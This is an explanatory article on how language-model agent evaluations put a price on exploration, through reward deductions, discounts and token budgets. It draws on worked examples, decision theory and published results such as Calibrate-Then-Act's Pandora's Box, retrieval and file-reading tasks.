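# Token budgets as the cost of exploration in language-model evaluations

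## Exploration, the value of information and how models use tokens

A language-model agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. The model writes a request for an action, and the software around it carries out the action and returns the result as text. Researchers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring the outcome, and this score is the reward. In many tasks the agent starts without some of the information it needs, so the evaluation also tests how the agent gathers information and when it stops.

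In the simplest case, an agent has a single search tool and a factual question, such as whether a little-known film came out in 1994 or 1995. It can answer from memory or search first. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses this kind of choice as one of its test settings, with at most one round of retrieval before the answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and nothing else counts, the agent has no reason to rely on memory. A search might correct a mistake, and it does no harm on average if the agent handles evidence sensibly. The same is true of every further search. An agent that reads every search result before giving the right year therefore scores the same as one that gives it immediately from memory.

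The two agents differ considerably outside the evaluation because, as Ding and colleagues point out, every additional step increases the expense of running the model, the delay and the burden on the user. They also observe that agents often explore by fixed routine. For example, ChatGPT's Deep Research asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches, and the coding agent SWE-agent begins by reading through the existing code. Such a routine suits some tasks but wastes effort on others. An evaluation can distinguish a well-judged search from a reflexive one only if searching carries a penalty.

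### What a search is worth

Exploration is any step an agent takes to learn something before committing to an answer, such as running a search, running a test or reading a file. The agent commits by submitting its answer, which ends the attempt. "Exploration" has a related meaning in bandit problems, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds and each pull yields both information and a payoff. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, warn against confusing these problems with ones where the trials only inform a later choice. Bandit algorithms assume an endless run of trials and so have no rule for when to stop, which is the main question here.

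The value of information is the expected gain in reward from learning something before committing to an answer, not yet counting the resources used to learn it. It equals the expected reward of the best answer after the search, averaged over the possible search results, minus the expected reward of the best answer now.

In the film example, say the agent's memory supports a probability of 0.6 for 1994 and 0.4 for 1995. Answering now means answering 1994, with an expected reward of 0.6. Say also that a search returns one page, and that such pages give the correct year nine times in ten. Two things can happen:

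- The page gives 1994. This has probability 0.58, and 1994 is then right with probability 0.93.
- The page gives 1995. This has probability 0.42, and 1995 is then right with probability 0.86.

Either way, the best answer is the year on the page, and the expected reward is 0.9. The value of information is therefore 0.3, so the search is worth doing if it subtracts 0.1 from the reward but not if it subtracts 0.35.

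Now suppose the agent has a better memory, which gives 1994 a probability of 0.95. A page that gives 1994 would not change its answer. A page that gives 1995 would lower the probability of 1994 to about 0.68, so the agent should still answer 1994. The expected reward is 0.95 with or without the search, so the value of information is zero. *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford teaching slide, states the general rule that information is worth nothing if it will not change the decision. Whether the agent should search therefore depends on its memory, even when the question and the search engine are the same.

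The same slide also states that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. The proof assumes an ideal agent that maximises expected reward and revises its probabilities correctly. A real model can fall short of this, for instance by dropping a right answer because one bad page contradicts it. But the rule explains why we learn so little from a score that doesn't penalise exploration. The agent with the good memory earns the same expected score whether or not it searches, while even a small penalty for searching would make not searching the better choice.

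Hay and colleagues prove a limit on how much an optimal agent explores when every step has the same cost. The expected number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one step. Perfect information here means learning the correct year for certain, which is worth 0.4 to the agent at 0.6. At a cost of 0.1 per search, that agent should make no more than four searches on average. At 0.001 the limit is 400, and it grows without bound as the cost approaches zero.

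The bound holds on average, but a single run can go well past it. Hay and colleagues give a case in which an optimal agent may spend more on deciding than the decision is worth, because new evidence can cancel earlier evidence. If one page gives 1994 and the next gives 1995, the agent is back at 0.6, where searching was worth the money. It can't recover what it has already spent, so searching is worth the money again.

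### Tokens and the agent loop

So far the cost of a search has been a number on the same scale as the reward. Agents also use tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, and their operators can count these directly. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. Different models can divide the same text differently, so a token count depends on both the text and the model.

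Tokens come in several kinds, and a single search produces all of them.

| Kind of token | What it is | In the film example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text that the model receives | The instructions, the question and, later, the search results |
| Cached input | Input that repeats an earlier request, so that the provider can reuse work it has already done | The instructions and the question, when they go to the model again after the search |
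| Reasoning | Tokens the model generates while thinking, before its visible answer or action | Comparing the two years, or working out whether to search |
| Visible output | Text that the model generates for the user or for a tool | The search query, then the answer |

These kinds of tokens overlap. Cached input is part of the input, and OpenAI counts reasoning tokens as output and bills them at the output rate, although the user never sees them as part of the answer. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as roughly 3,300 output tokens. Answering from memory can therefore be expensive, because an agent that never searches may still have used thousands of tokens before replying with a single year. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning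 models*, its recent models can also reason between tool calls, so a search may lead to more reasoning tokens.

Input grows for a different reason, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message instead. Each request is stateless, meaning that it has to contain everything the model needs to continue. OpenAI's interface also allows a request to refer back to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use this option, partly because some customers do not want OpenAI to store their data.

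Because each request repeats the earlier context, total input grows faster than the number of steps. If an agent's first request is 1,000 tokens long and each step adds 500, its tenth request is 5,500 tokens long, and the ten requests together contain 32,500 tokens of input. Twenty requests contain 115,000, about three and a half times as many for twice the steps. Bolin describes the growth in the data sent as quadratic.

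Caching removes much of the computing work, even though each new prompt still repeats the old one in full. The provider can reuse its earlier processing of the repeated text, so when caching succeeds, the work of running the model grows only linearly with the length of the conversation. Reuse works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. If the list of available tools changes partway through, for example, the reuse fails and the model must process the old text again.

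A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, including both input and output. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there. In an example conversation in OpenAI's guide, reasoning tokens are dropped after each step, whereas Codex sends earlier reasoning back in encrypted form along with the tool results.

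For an agent deciding whether to search, the number of tokens a search will use is therefore not fixed. The total includes the query, the returned text and any thinking that text prompts, and every later request includes the returned text again as input. A 400-token result adds 3,600 input tokens in total if it arrives after the first of ten requests, but only 400 if it arrives just before the last. Whether to count that repeated input, and at what rate, is an accounting choice that can change which agent appears more efficient.

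### Thinking as an action with a price

Reasoning tokens don't quite fit the picture of an agent that explores and then commits. Thinking brings in no new facts from outside, but like a search, it uses tokens and can change the answer. Researchers were treating thought this way long before language models. By Hay and colleagues' account, the idea grew out of Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information. Two years later, James Matheson noted that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem that can be analysed the same way, and Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search on that basis.

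Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form around 1990, in work on game-playing programs. Their central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from carrying out a computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computing involved. Unlike the value of information, it is already net of cost. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, an online reissue of a 1990 paper) gives the resulting rule, under which a program keeps carrying out the computation with the highest expected benefit net of cost until none has a positive value, then makes the best move.

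The rule is hard to apply because it depends on "continuing optimally". *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) had already found it untenable in general to simplify the problem by judging each computation as though it were the last. In the film example, one page is worth nothing to the agent at 0.95, so an agent using this simplification would never search, however little each search subtracted from its reward. Two independent pages that both give 1995, however, would be enough to overturn the answer. A plan to search once, and a second time only if the first page gives 1995, raises the expected reward from 0.95 to 0.981. If each search subtracts 0.01 from the reward, the plan subtracts about 0.011 on average, so it is worth following. An agent that looks only one step ahead will never find this plan. Looking further ahead is difficult because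 deciding whether to compute itself takes computation, and Callaway and colleagues describe exact calculation of the best sequence of computations as intractable.

Psychologists have used the same trade-off to study people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental strategy for a situation as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected cost of the time and mental resources it uses. This is an opportunity cost, because effort used on one decision is no longer available for later ones. Lieder and Griffiths contrast their approach with George Stigler's economics of information, which includes the cost of visiting several shops to compare prices but not the cost of thinking about those prices. In their account, evolution and learning have mostly solved the problem of choosing a strategy in advance, so people can use simple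 rules that work well enough instead of solving it for each decision.

This idea extends easily to language models, because the length of their reasoning can be measured in tokens. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a training method by De Sabbata and colleagues that scores a stretch of reasoning by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens used. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) places reasoning models in the same line of thought, which it traces to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality in the 1950s.

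An evaluator can therefore penalize exploration in two ways. One is to reduce the reward, either by a set amount for each search or slightly with each step. The other is to leave the reward unchanged and limit the agent's tokens or put a price on each one. Reward deductions apply only to the steps the evaluator chooses to penalize, which usually don't include thinking. Token counts cover everything the model reads and writes, including any reasoning about whether a search is worthwhile. An ideal agent might behave identically under both methods, given a suitable exchange rate between tokens and reward. It is less obvious whether the choice matters for the models people actually test, and for what evaluators can conclude about them.

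## Charging for information by reducing the score

Reward charging, which lowers an agent's score for each piece of information it gathers, usually takes one of two forms. A deduction subtracts a fixed amount, c, for each query, so an agent whose answer scores s after n queries receives s − cn. A discount multiplies the score by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each query, so the same agent receives γⁿs. A γ of 0.9 removes a tenth of the remaining score with each query, while a γ of 0.2 removes four-fifths.

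### Deductions and discounts

A deduction is easy to compare with the value of information because both are amounts of reward. *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a deduction, c, when an assistant asks the user a clarifying question before acting. The language model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, then simulates the answers to several candidate questions. The method uses these estimates to compute each question's value of information, subtracts c and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, the assistant acts without asking another. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, although it looks only one question ahead.

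When each question deducts a fixed amount from the score, whether an agent should ask depends on the stakes. In one of their tests, a correct guess at an animal is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. A question that raises the chance of being right by 0.05 is worth 0.05 in the first game and 0.5 in the second, so if asking deducts 0.1, only the diagnosing agent should ask. Under a discount, the stakes would make no difference, because the larger reward would multiply the agent's expected score by ten whether or not it asked first.

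Some researchers also subtract penalties from the reward when training models. *MemRetriever* (2026) describes a system that searches an agent's long-term memory and is rewarded during training for each new piece of relevant evidence, minus a small penalty for each query. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2025) give the model the penalty sizes as an input, so that one trained model can serve users with different priorities. In their example, the model asks a clarifying question when the penalty for extra turns is low, covers several readings of the request when the penalty for long responses is low, and guesses when both penalties are high.

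Deductions also give bandit problems a stopping rule, which they ordinarily lack. Schur, Lago and Fiez, in *The Price of Knowledge*, study a gambler who may pull any machine but must pay a known fee to see what the pull earned. They prove that any strategy can be matched or beaten by one that pays for all its observations first and then plays a single machine for the rest of the game. The proof moves the original strategy's paid observations to the front, which loses nothing because the gambler learns nothing from unobserved pulls and the odds don't change over time.

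Discounts vary more in form. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) reduces the accuracy score for a correct answer by a single factor if the model searched at all, no matter how many times. One of the discounts in *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. It multiplies the reward by 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the dataset, for each search beyond the number used in the correct attempt with the fewest searches. If the model sometimes gets the answer from memory, every search lowers its reward. If every correct attempt needed at least one search, the first search doesn't lower the reward.

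Deductions and discounts can lead to opposite decisions, even when they look equally severe. In the film example, the agent has a 0.6 chance of being right from memory and a 0.9 chance after a search. A discount of γ = 0.7 lowers the average reward for searching by 0.27, so a deduction of 0.27 is equivalent, and searching is just worthwhile under either. For an obscure question where the chance is 0.05 from memory and 0.10 after a search, searching yields 0.07 under the discount, which is still better than guessing, but −0.17 under the deduction, which is far worse.

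A discount reduces only rewards that the agent would otherwise have won. Whether further searching is worthwhile therefore depends on the ratio between the chances of success with and without it, whereas under a deduction it depends on the difference. An agent that is bound to fail loses nothing under a discount, however long it searches. Discounts are thus a poor model of a search bill, which the operator has to pay whether or not the answer is right.

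### Pandora's Box

Ding and colleagues' *Calibrate-Then-Act* is a detailed study of discounts in language-model agents across three tasks. A wrong answer earns nothing in any of them.

| Task | How the agent can explore | Reward for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pandora's Box | Check whether a chosen box holds the prize | γᵗ after t checks |
| Factual questions | Retrieve a document | γᵗ after t retrievals |
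| File reading | Test one feature of the file's format, or run code | uᵐvⁿ after m tests and n code runs, where u and v are the two discounts |

The method separates two of an agent's tasks, judging how uncertain it is and deciding what to do about it. Ding and colleagues estimate the relevant probabilities outside the agent and put them in its prompt, then leave the decision to the agent. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025 that can run with or without a thinking stage before each action.

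The first task adapts a classic problem in the economics of search. According to *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), Martin Weitzman introduced the problem in 1979. An agent faces several boxes, each with a hidden value drawn from a known distribution and a cost for opening it. The agent tries to maximize the value of the box it takes minus the total cost of the boxes it opens. Weitzman's solution gives each box an index, the sure payoff at which opening the box would just break even. For example, suppose a box costs 0.1 to open and holds 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its index is 0.8, because an agent that already has 0.8 would gain 0.2 half the time, for an average gain of 0.1, which equals the cost. The agent opens boxes in descending order of index and stops once it has found a value higher than every remaining index.

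In Weitzman's problem, the agent can take only a box that it has opened. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) covers the version where the agent may also take an unopened box, much as a language model may answer from memory. Simple ranking rules are no longer optimal in this version, because the best order for inspecting two boxes can depend on what a third one contained.

Ding and colleagues also let the agent take an unopened box, but they simplify the rest. Exactly one box holds a prize, worth 1, and the agent may know each box's probability of holding it. At each step the agent either checks a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ, or commits to one. They ran 100 games with three boxes each, drawing γ from 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The table below gives the percentage of games in which the model's actions matched the optimal policy, with the model's average reward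 in brackets. The optimal policy earned 0.649 on average.

| | Probabilities withheld | Probabilities stated |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 11% (0.441) | 20% (0.436) |
| Thinking on | 23% (0.476) | 94% (0.625) |

Much of the headline rise from 23% to 94% reflects information that the 23% agent lacked, rather than better judgement. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can pick the most likely box only by luck, about one time in three, so it can't expect to match the optimal policy in more than about 33% of games. Comparing 20% with 94% is a fairer test of the model's judgement, because both agents knew the probabilities and only one could think before acting.

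In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Without thinking, the model checked the least likely box, then the most likely one, and then committed to the third. Its choice was correct, but the two checks had discounted its reward to 0.04. With thinking, it calculated that checking the most likely box first was worth 0.192 on average and committing to that box immediately was worth 0.68, so it committed.

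### An error in the stated threshold

In the main text, Ding and colleagues summarise the optimal policy as a threshold rule. The agent commits to the most likely remaining box if its probability exceeds γ and checks otherwise. This rule is wrong when three or more boxes remain.

Say there are three equally likely boxes and γ is 0.35. Each box has a probability of 1/3, which is less than 0.35, so under the stated rule the agent should check one first. The right choice follows from backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back from there:

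1. With one box left, the prize must be in it. The agent commits, and the position is worth 1.
2. With two equally likely boxes left, committing is worth 0.5. Checking either box reveals where the prize is, but the discount reduces the reward to 0.35. The agent should commit, so the position is worth 0.5.
3. With all three boxes left, committing is worth 0.333. Checking one finds the prize with probability 1/3 and otherwise leads to the two-box position. This is worth 0.35 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5), or 0.233. The agent should commit.

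Following the stated rule would therefore lower the agent's expected score by 0.1, or 30%. With three equally likely boxes, checking is better only when γ is above 1/2, so the rule gives the wrong action for any γ between 1/3 and 1/2.

Comparing γ with the best box's probability rests on the assumption that a single check always reveals where the prize is, which would make checking worth exactly γ. This is true with two boxes, since ruling out one identifies the other. With three or more, a failed check leaves the agent unsure, so checking is worth less than γ. An agent is therefore always right to commit when the best box's probability exceeds γ, but it may also be right to commit when the probability is lower.

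The paper's Appendix H contains the correct procedure, which compares the value of committing with the value of checking at each stage, as above. Ding and colleagues scored the models against that procedure rather than the threshold, so the error doesn't affect the match rates.

### Retrieving or answering from memory

The second task returns to the choice between searching and relying on memory. The agent answers questions from PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, and can retrieve a document before answering. It should retrieve when γ times its accuracy after retrieval is at least its accuracy without retrieval.

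Ding and colleagues report that the model was right 22.6% of the time when it never retrieved and 57.8% of the time when it always did. For a question with these chances, retrieval is worthwhile when γ is at least 0.226/0.578, or about 0.39. They drew γ uniformly between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question, so retrieval was worthwhile slightly less than half the time for an average question. But individual questions differ widely. If retrieval always gives a 57.8% chance of a correct answer, an agent with less than about a 6% chance of answering correctly from memory should retrieve at every γ in the range, while one with more than about a 38% chance should never retrieve.

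The agent therefore needs a good estimate of its own accuracy. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues cut this gap to about 3 points with a statistical adjustment fitted to other questions.

| Agent | Retrieval rate | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieves | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
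| Model decides, thinking off | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model decides, thinking on | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Model decides, thinking on and corrected confidence stated | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

Without thinking, the model retrieved almost every time, however much this reduced its score. With thinking, it retrieved less often and answered less accurately, but its reward rose because retrieval reduced its score less often. An agent that decided only by γ, retrieving when it was above 0.39 and answering from memory when it was below, would earn about 0.26 given the average accuracies. The thinking model earned somewhat more, so it probably considered the question as well as γ.

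Supplying the corrected confidence improved the pattern of decisions more than it improved the reward. A plot of the individual choices shows a boundary close to the optimal one when the corrected confidence is supplied, and little structure otherwise. But the reward rose by only 0.01 over 1,000 questions, and the paper's significance tests cover only the file-reading task. The Pandora's Box result is much stronger evidence that stated probabilities help.

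### Testing a file before writing code

In the third task, the agent answers a question about a data file without knowing which of three characters separates the columns, which of two quotation marks the file uses, or whether to skip the first row. A test reveals one of these features for certain. The agent can instead guess all three and run code, then try again if the code fails. File names contain clues to the format, so an agent that has learned what the clues mean should guess more often when they are strong and running code reduces the score only slightly.

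Ding and colleagues varied the relative penalty for the two actions, from a code run penalised half as much as a test to one penalised four times as much. They also trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns more reward, using the discounted score as the reward. Training raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 and accuracy from 95.8% to 99.7%. Yet the trained agent never tried code before running a test, at any penalty ratio. It had learned a fixed routine even though every extra test had lowered its reward.

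An agent trained with estimated format probabilities in its prompt earned an average reward of 0.268, and its behaviour changed with the penalties. Its advantage over the routine agent was significant when the penalty for a code run was half that for a test or equal to it, and disappeared when the penalty for code was larger. This is expected, because testing first is a sensible routine when failed code carries a large penalty. When Ding and colleagues replaced the estimated probabilities with confident but wrong ones, the reward fell to 0.203, well below that of the agent given none.

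One of the published examples suggests that even the better agent was some way from optimal. The model estimated a probability of 0.85 that semicolons separated the columns, 0.59 for the likelier quotation mark and 0.61 that no row was skipped. Each test multiplied the reward by 0.77 and each code run by about 0.35. The model chose to test the separator, the feature it was surest about, and the quotation mark. If its estimates are right, its best continuation from there is to run the third test too, for an expected reward of about 0.16. It could have earned about 0.19 by assuming the semicolon and testing the other two features. Ding and colleagues offer the example to illustrate the cost-aware behaviour they intended, and the model did discuss the costs.

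Gul and colleagues found a similar routine in a different setting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, to answer questions with a penalty for searching. With a penalty taken from earlier work, it made exactly one search per question on the Natural Questions dataset, even when it could have answered from memory. Showing the model examples with varied numbers of searches before the main training didn't change this by itself on this dataset. Combined with a harsher penalty, the examples reduced the average to 0.64 searches per question, while accuracy fell from 58.9% to 56.4%. So an agent that explores by routine may be responding to a penalty that is too weak, or may never have tried the alternatives during training.

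### Strengths and limits of the design

The main advantage of reward charging is that the evaluator can often compute the best possible behaviour. In Pandora's Box, the evaluator can check whether each action is optimal, so an agent doesn't get credit for a bad decision that happened to turn out well. Supplying the missing probabilities and seeing what improves also shows whether an agent has poor self-knowledge or weighs costs badly. The evaluator can even change the cost without changing the task, as Ding and colleagues did by giving agents the same file at four cost ratios. All of this would be harder to do cleanly if the cost were a real search bill.

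The drawback is that the experimenter has to invent the penalty. In the retrieval task γ averaged 0.375, so a typical retrieval removed more than 60% of the reward. That figure does not follow from the resources needed to fetch a document, and the ranking of agents depends on it. If γ had ranged from 0.9 to 1, the model that retrieved almost every time would have earned about 0.59, while the thinking model could have earned no more than 0.501, its accuracy, unless it had changed its behaviour. It might well have done so, since it was given γ, but its advantage in the published results was measured with a heavy penalty on retrieval.

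In the prompt, Ding and colleagues also tell the model that it is a rational agent, give it the value of γ and the reward formula, and warn it that retrieving reduces the reward. The 94% match rate therefore shows that a small model can solve a decision problem when the prompt sets it out in full. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do if the prompt didn't mention the cost of retrieving, or if that cost didn't affect its score.

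Finally, the discounts don't cover the thinking a model does to decide whether information is worth the deduction. In Pandora's Box, with the probabilities stated, thinking raised the average reward from 0.436 to 0.625, so it was worthwhile only if the deduction for it would have been less than 0.189 per game. The gain in the retrieval task was only 0.039 per question, so the limit there is much lower. Without a set deduction per reasoning token, we can't tell whether thinking was worthwhile in either task. Dong and colleagues similarly leave out the computation used to simulate answers to every candidate question, because their c represents only the user's time and effort.

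The same gap exists in ARC-AGI-3, a prominent benchmark made up of games without instructions, in which an agent has to discover the rules by playing. Under the scoring rules published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, an agent that takes twice as many actions on a level as a typical first-time human player gets a quarter of the marks for that level. Reasoning steps and tool calls that don't affect the game don't count as actions, and the cost of a run doesn't affect its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It scored 98.6%, and the run cost $17,332. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7%, and the run cost $23,457.

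## Charging for information in tokens

An evaluator can charge for the tokens a model uses to explore, either by deducting them from a budget or by setting a price per token. The model's thinking, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out of its scores, then comes out of the same allowance as its searches and its answer. The evaluator has to record the tokens each model call uses, set a rule for what happens at the limit, and decide what to tell the model.

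### The token ledger

To enforce a token budget, the software has to check the worst case before each call, because if it only counts tokens afterwards, the model may pass the limit in the middle of a reply. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that samples several solutions to a reasoning problem and, if they disagree, has the same model judge them in pairs. Suppose a run has used C tokens out of a budget of B, the next prompt is P tokens long and the reply can be at most L tokens. The software makes the call only if C + P + L ≤ B. Afterwards it adds the actual length of the prompt and the reply to C.

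The check ensures that no run exceeds its budget, but it can leave tokens unused. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, the prompt is 200 and replies can run to 1,024, the limit in BOSS. A first reply of 700 tokens brings the total to 900. A second call could use up to 1,224, so the software blocks it, even though another 700-token reply would have fitted.

*Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) also reserves enough tokens for the longest allowed reply before each call and releases whatever the model doesn't use. But it counts each input token as 0.17 of an output token, because that is the ratio of their prices for the model it uses, GPT-5.4 mini. A call with a 3,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply therefore counts as 710 "output-equivalent" tokens, compared with 3,200 tokens in BOSS. Whether prices make good weights is a separate measurement problem.

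A ledger can also count each piece of text once, no matter how often the software resends it. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to a feature of its Claude models, gives the example of an agent that checks code for security problems in three requests. The agent generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results, so its budget falls by 19,000. The software sends about 20,800 tokens of input over the three requests, much of it repeated. The BOSS ledger would count all of that input plus the 15,000 generated tokens, for a total of about 35,800.

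### What happens at the limit

A hard cap is a token limit that ends the run, and evaluators differ in how they handle runs that reach it. Nolasque and colleagues score them as wrong. Chang and colleagues return the most common answer so far if there is no room for another solution, which happened in 65.6% of runs with a cap of 2,000 tokens and 1.2% with a cap of 8,000. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, intervene slightly earlier. Their agent explores several lines of research as branches of a tree. If it has not proposed an answer by the time it runs out of tool calls or has less than a set fraction of its tokens left, the software picks the most promising branch and instructs the model to answer from the evidence there.

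Commercial tools have similar rules. According to Docker's *Budget*, the company's agent software stops a run that crosses a limit on money, tokens or working time, and gives a message naming that limit. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains that Anthropic's hosted agents pause at an enforced spending cap, which the operator can then raise or remove.

If running out of tokens scores zero, an agent has to reserve enough to write its answer, even when it already has good evidence. If a fallback forces an answer at the limit, the agent can safely use almost all of its tokens. However, the score is then harder to interpret, because the software triggered the answer and the agent may never have committed to one on its own.

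### What the model knows about its budget

BOSS does not tell the model its budget. The prompt contains only the problem and instructions on how to answer, and the software determines whether to sample again, start judging or stop. A good score is therefore evidence about the software, not about the model's ability to judge whether using more tokens is worthwhile.

Li and colleagues give the model a hint about the budget when it makes its initial plan. After that, only the software tracks the remaining budget. It counts tool calls and output tokens separately, and sets r to the smaller of the two fractions remaining. The model scores each branch for progress, and the software picks a branch to extend with probability proportional to the branch's score raised to the power 1/r. If two branches score 0.8 and 0.4, the software picks the higher-scoring one two-thirds of the time when the budget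 is full, and 94% of the time when a quarter is left.

With GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, this method answered 33.8% of multi-step questions correctly using at most five tool calls and 2,000 output tokens. Majority voting over independent attempts reached 33.4% with both limits four times as high. In a separate test at a middle budget, the full method answered 38.8% correctly, compared with 30.9% for a version that ignored the remaining budget when choosing branches.

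A visible balance shows the model its running token count. Anthropic first did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, these models receive a note after each tool call that says, for example, that they have used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and have 165,000 left. The total is the size of the context window, so the note shows how much room the model has left but doesn't indicate how many tokens the operator wants it to use.

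Task budgets, which most of Anthropic's recent models support, let the operator choose the total instead, with a minimum of 20,000 tokens. The model sees a countdown that covers its thinking, tool calls, tool results and visible output. The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it to avoid stopping in the middle of an action, and operators who want a hard limit must set one separately on the output of each request. An evaluator who uses task budgets should therefore record any overrun as one of the results.

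Under a hard cap, a model needs to account for its remaining tokens when deciding whether to search again. The same search may be sensible with 20,000 tokens left and a mistake with 3,500. If each token instead carries a fixed penalty, the tokens already spent have no bearing on whether the next search is worthwhile.

### A minimum budget for planning

Nolasque and colleagues used their ledger to find how large a budget must be before planning and checking are worth the tokens they use. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports, each requiring at least two steps of arithmetic, under 14 budgets. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned its queries, retrieved evidence, drafted an answer and passed it to an automatic checker, which could verify the arithmetic and citations but had no access to the right answer. At larger budgets, the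 second system could also write more drafts and repair rejected ones.

| Budget (output-equivalent tokens) | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

The crossover between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens is statistically solid, but it mostly reflects how many calls fit in the budget. At 1,000 tokens, the planning system averaged 1.01 calls per question, so it made its plan and then almost never had room for a draft. A shorter plan or reserving fewer tokens for the reply would probably have moved the crossover to a smaller budget.

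Results at the upper end of the range are weaker evidence about the effect of tokens than they seem. The single-call system can produce at most 256 output tokens, so it could use up the 42,000-token budget only with a prompt of about 250,000 input tokens. The budget is therefore very unlikely to have limited it. Its accuracy more than doubled because Nolasque and colleagues also let it retrieve more evidence as the budget rose, from two items at 1,000 tokens to 18 at 42,000. Neither system chose how many tokens to use, since the experimenters had fixed both procedures by hand.

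### The shadow price of a token

An agent that does choose has to divide its tokens among competing uses. Suppose an agent must answer twenty questions with 30,000 tokens in total. A direct answer takes 300 tokens and is right with probability 0.226, while an answer after a search takes 3,000 tokens and is right with probability 0.578. The token counts are invented, but the probabilities are the average accuracies from Ding and colleagues' retrieval task.

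Answering every question directly takes 6,000 tokens, and each search adds 2,700. The remaining 24,000 tokens are enough for eight searches, so the agent can expect 12 × 0.226 + 8 × 0.578 = 7.34 correct answers. Each search raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.352, or about 0.00013 per token. This is roughly the shadow price of the budget, the extra expected reward that one more token would bring.

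The general version uses a standard method for optimising under a limit. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, with expected reward R(π) and expected token use T(π). The problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to T(π) ≤ B.

The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective, using a multiplier λ that is at least zero:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(T(π) − B).

The term λB is the same for every policy, so for a given λ the best policy maximises R(π) − λT(π). This is reward charging, which deducts λ for every token. When a suitable λ exists, the policy that is best for that λ is also best under the budget, and λ is the shadow price. If the agent has more tokens than it can use, λ is zero.

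Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, apply this method to a batch of problems that share a token budget. They assume that reasoning about a problem is worthless until it reaches some threshold length τ, then becomes useful quickly, and eventually does harm if it goes on too long. Their formula for the value of t tokens beyond the threshold is α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)), where α sets how fast the value first rises and β how soon it falls off. Setting the slope of this curve equal to λ gives the best length:

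t* = τ + (1/β)[1 − W(λe/α)].

Here W is the Lambert function, the inverse of we^w. When tokens are plentiful and λ is near zero, W is also near zero, and the model reasons almost up to the peak of the curve, at τ + 1/β. A higher λ moves t* towards the threshold.

The formula applies only if the problem's value at t* exceeds λt*, the charge for all its tokens, including those used to reach the threshold. Otherwise the best allocation is zero. For example, suppose λ is 0.001 and two problems have curves that each reach a peak value of 1 at 200 tokens past the threshold. If the threshold is 400 tokens, t* is 566, where the value is 0.98 and the charge is 0.57. If the threshold is 1,000 tokens, t* is 1,166, where the value is still 0.98 but the charge is 1.17, so the model should not attempt the problem.

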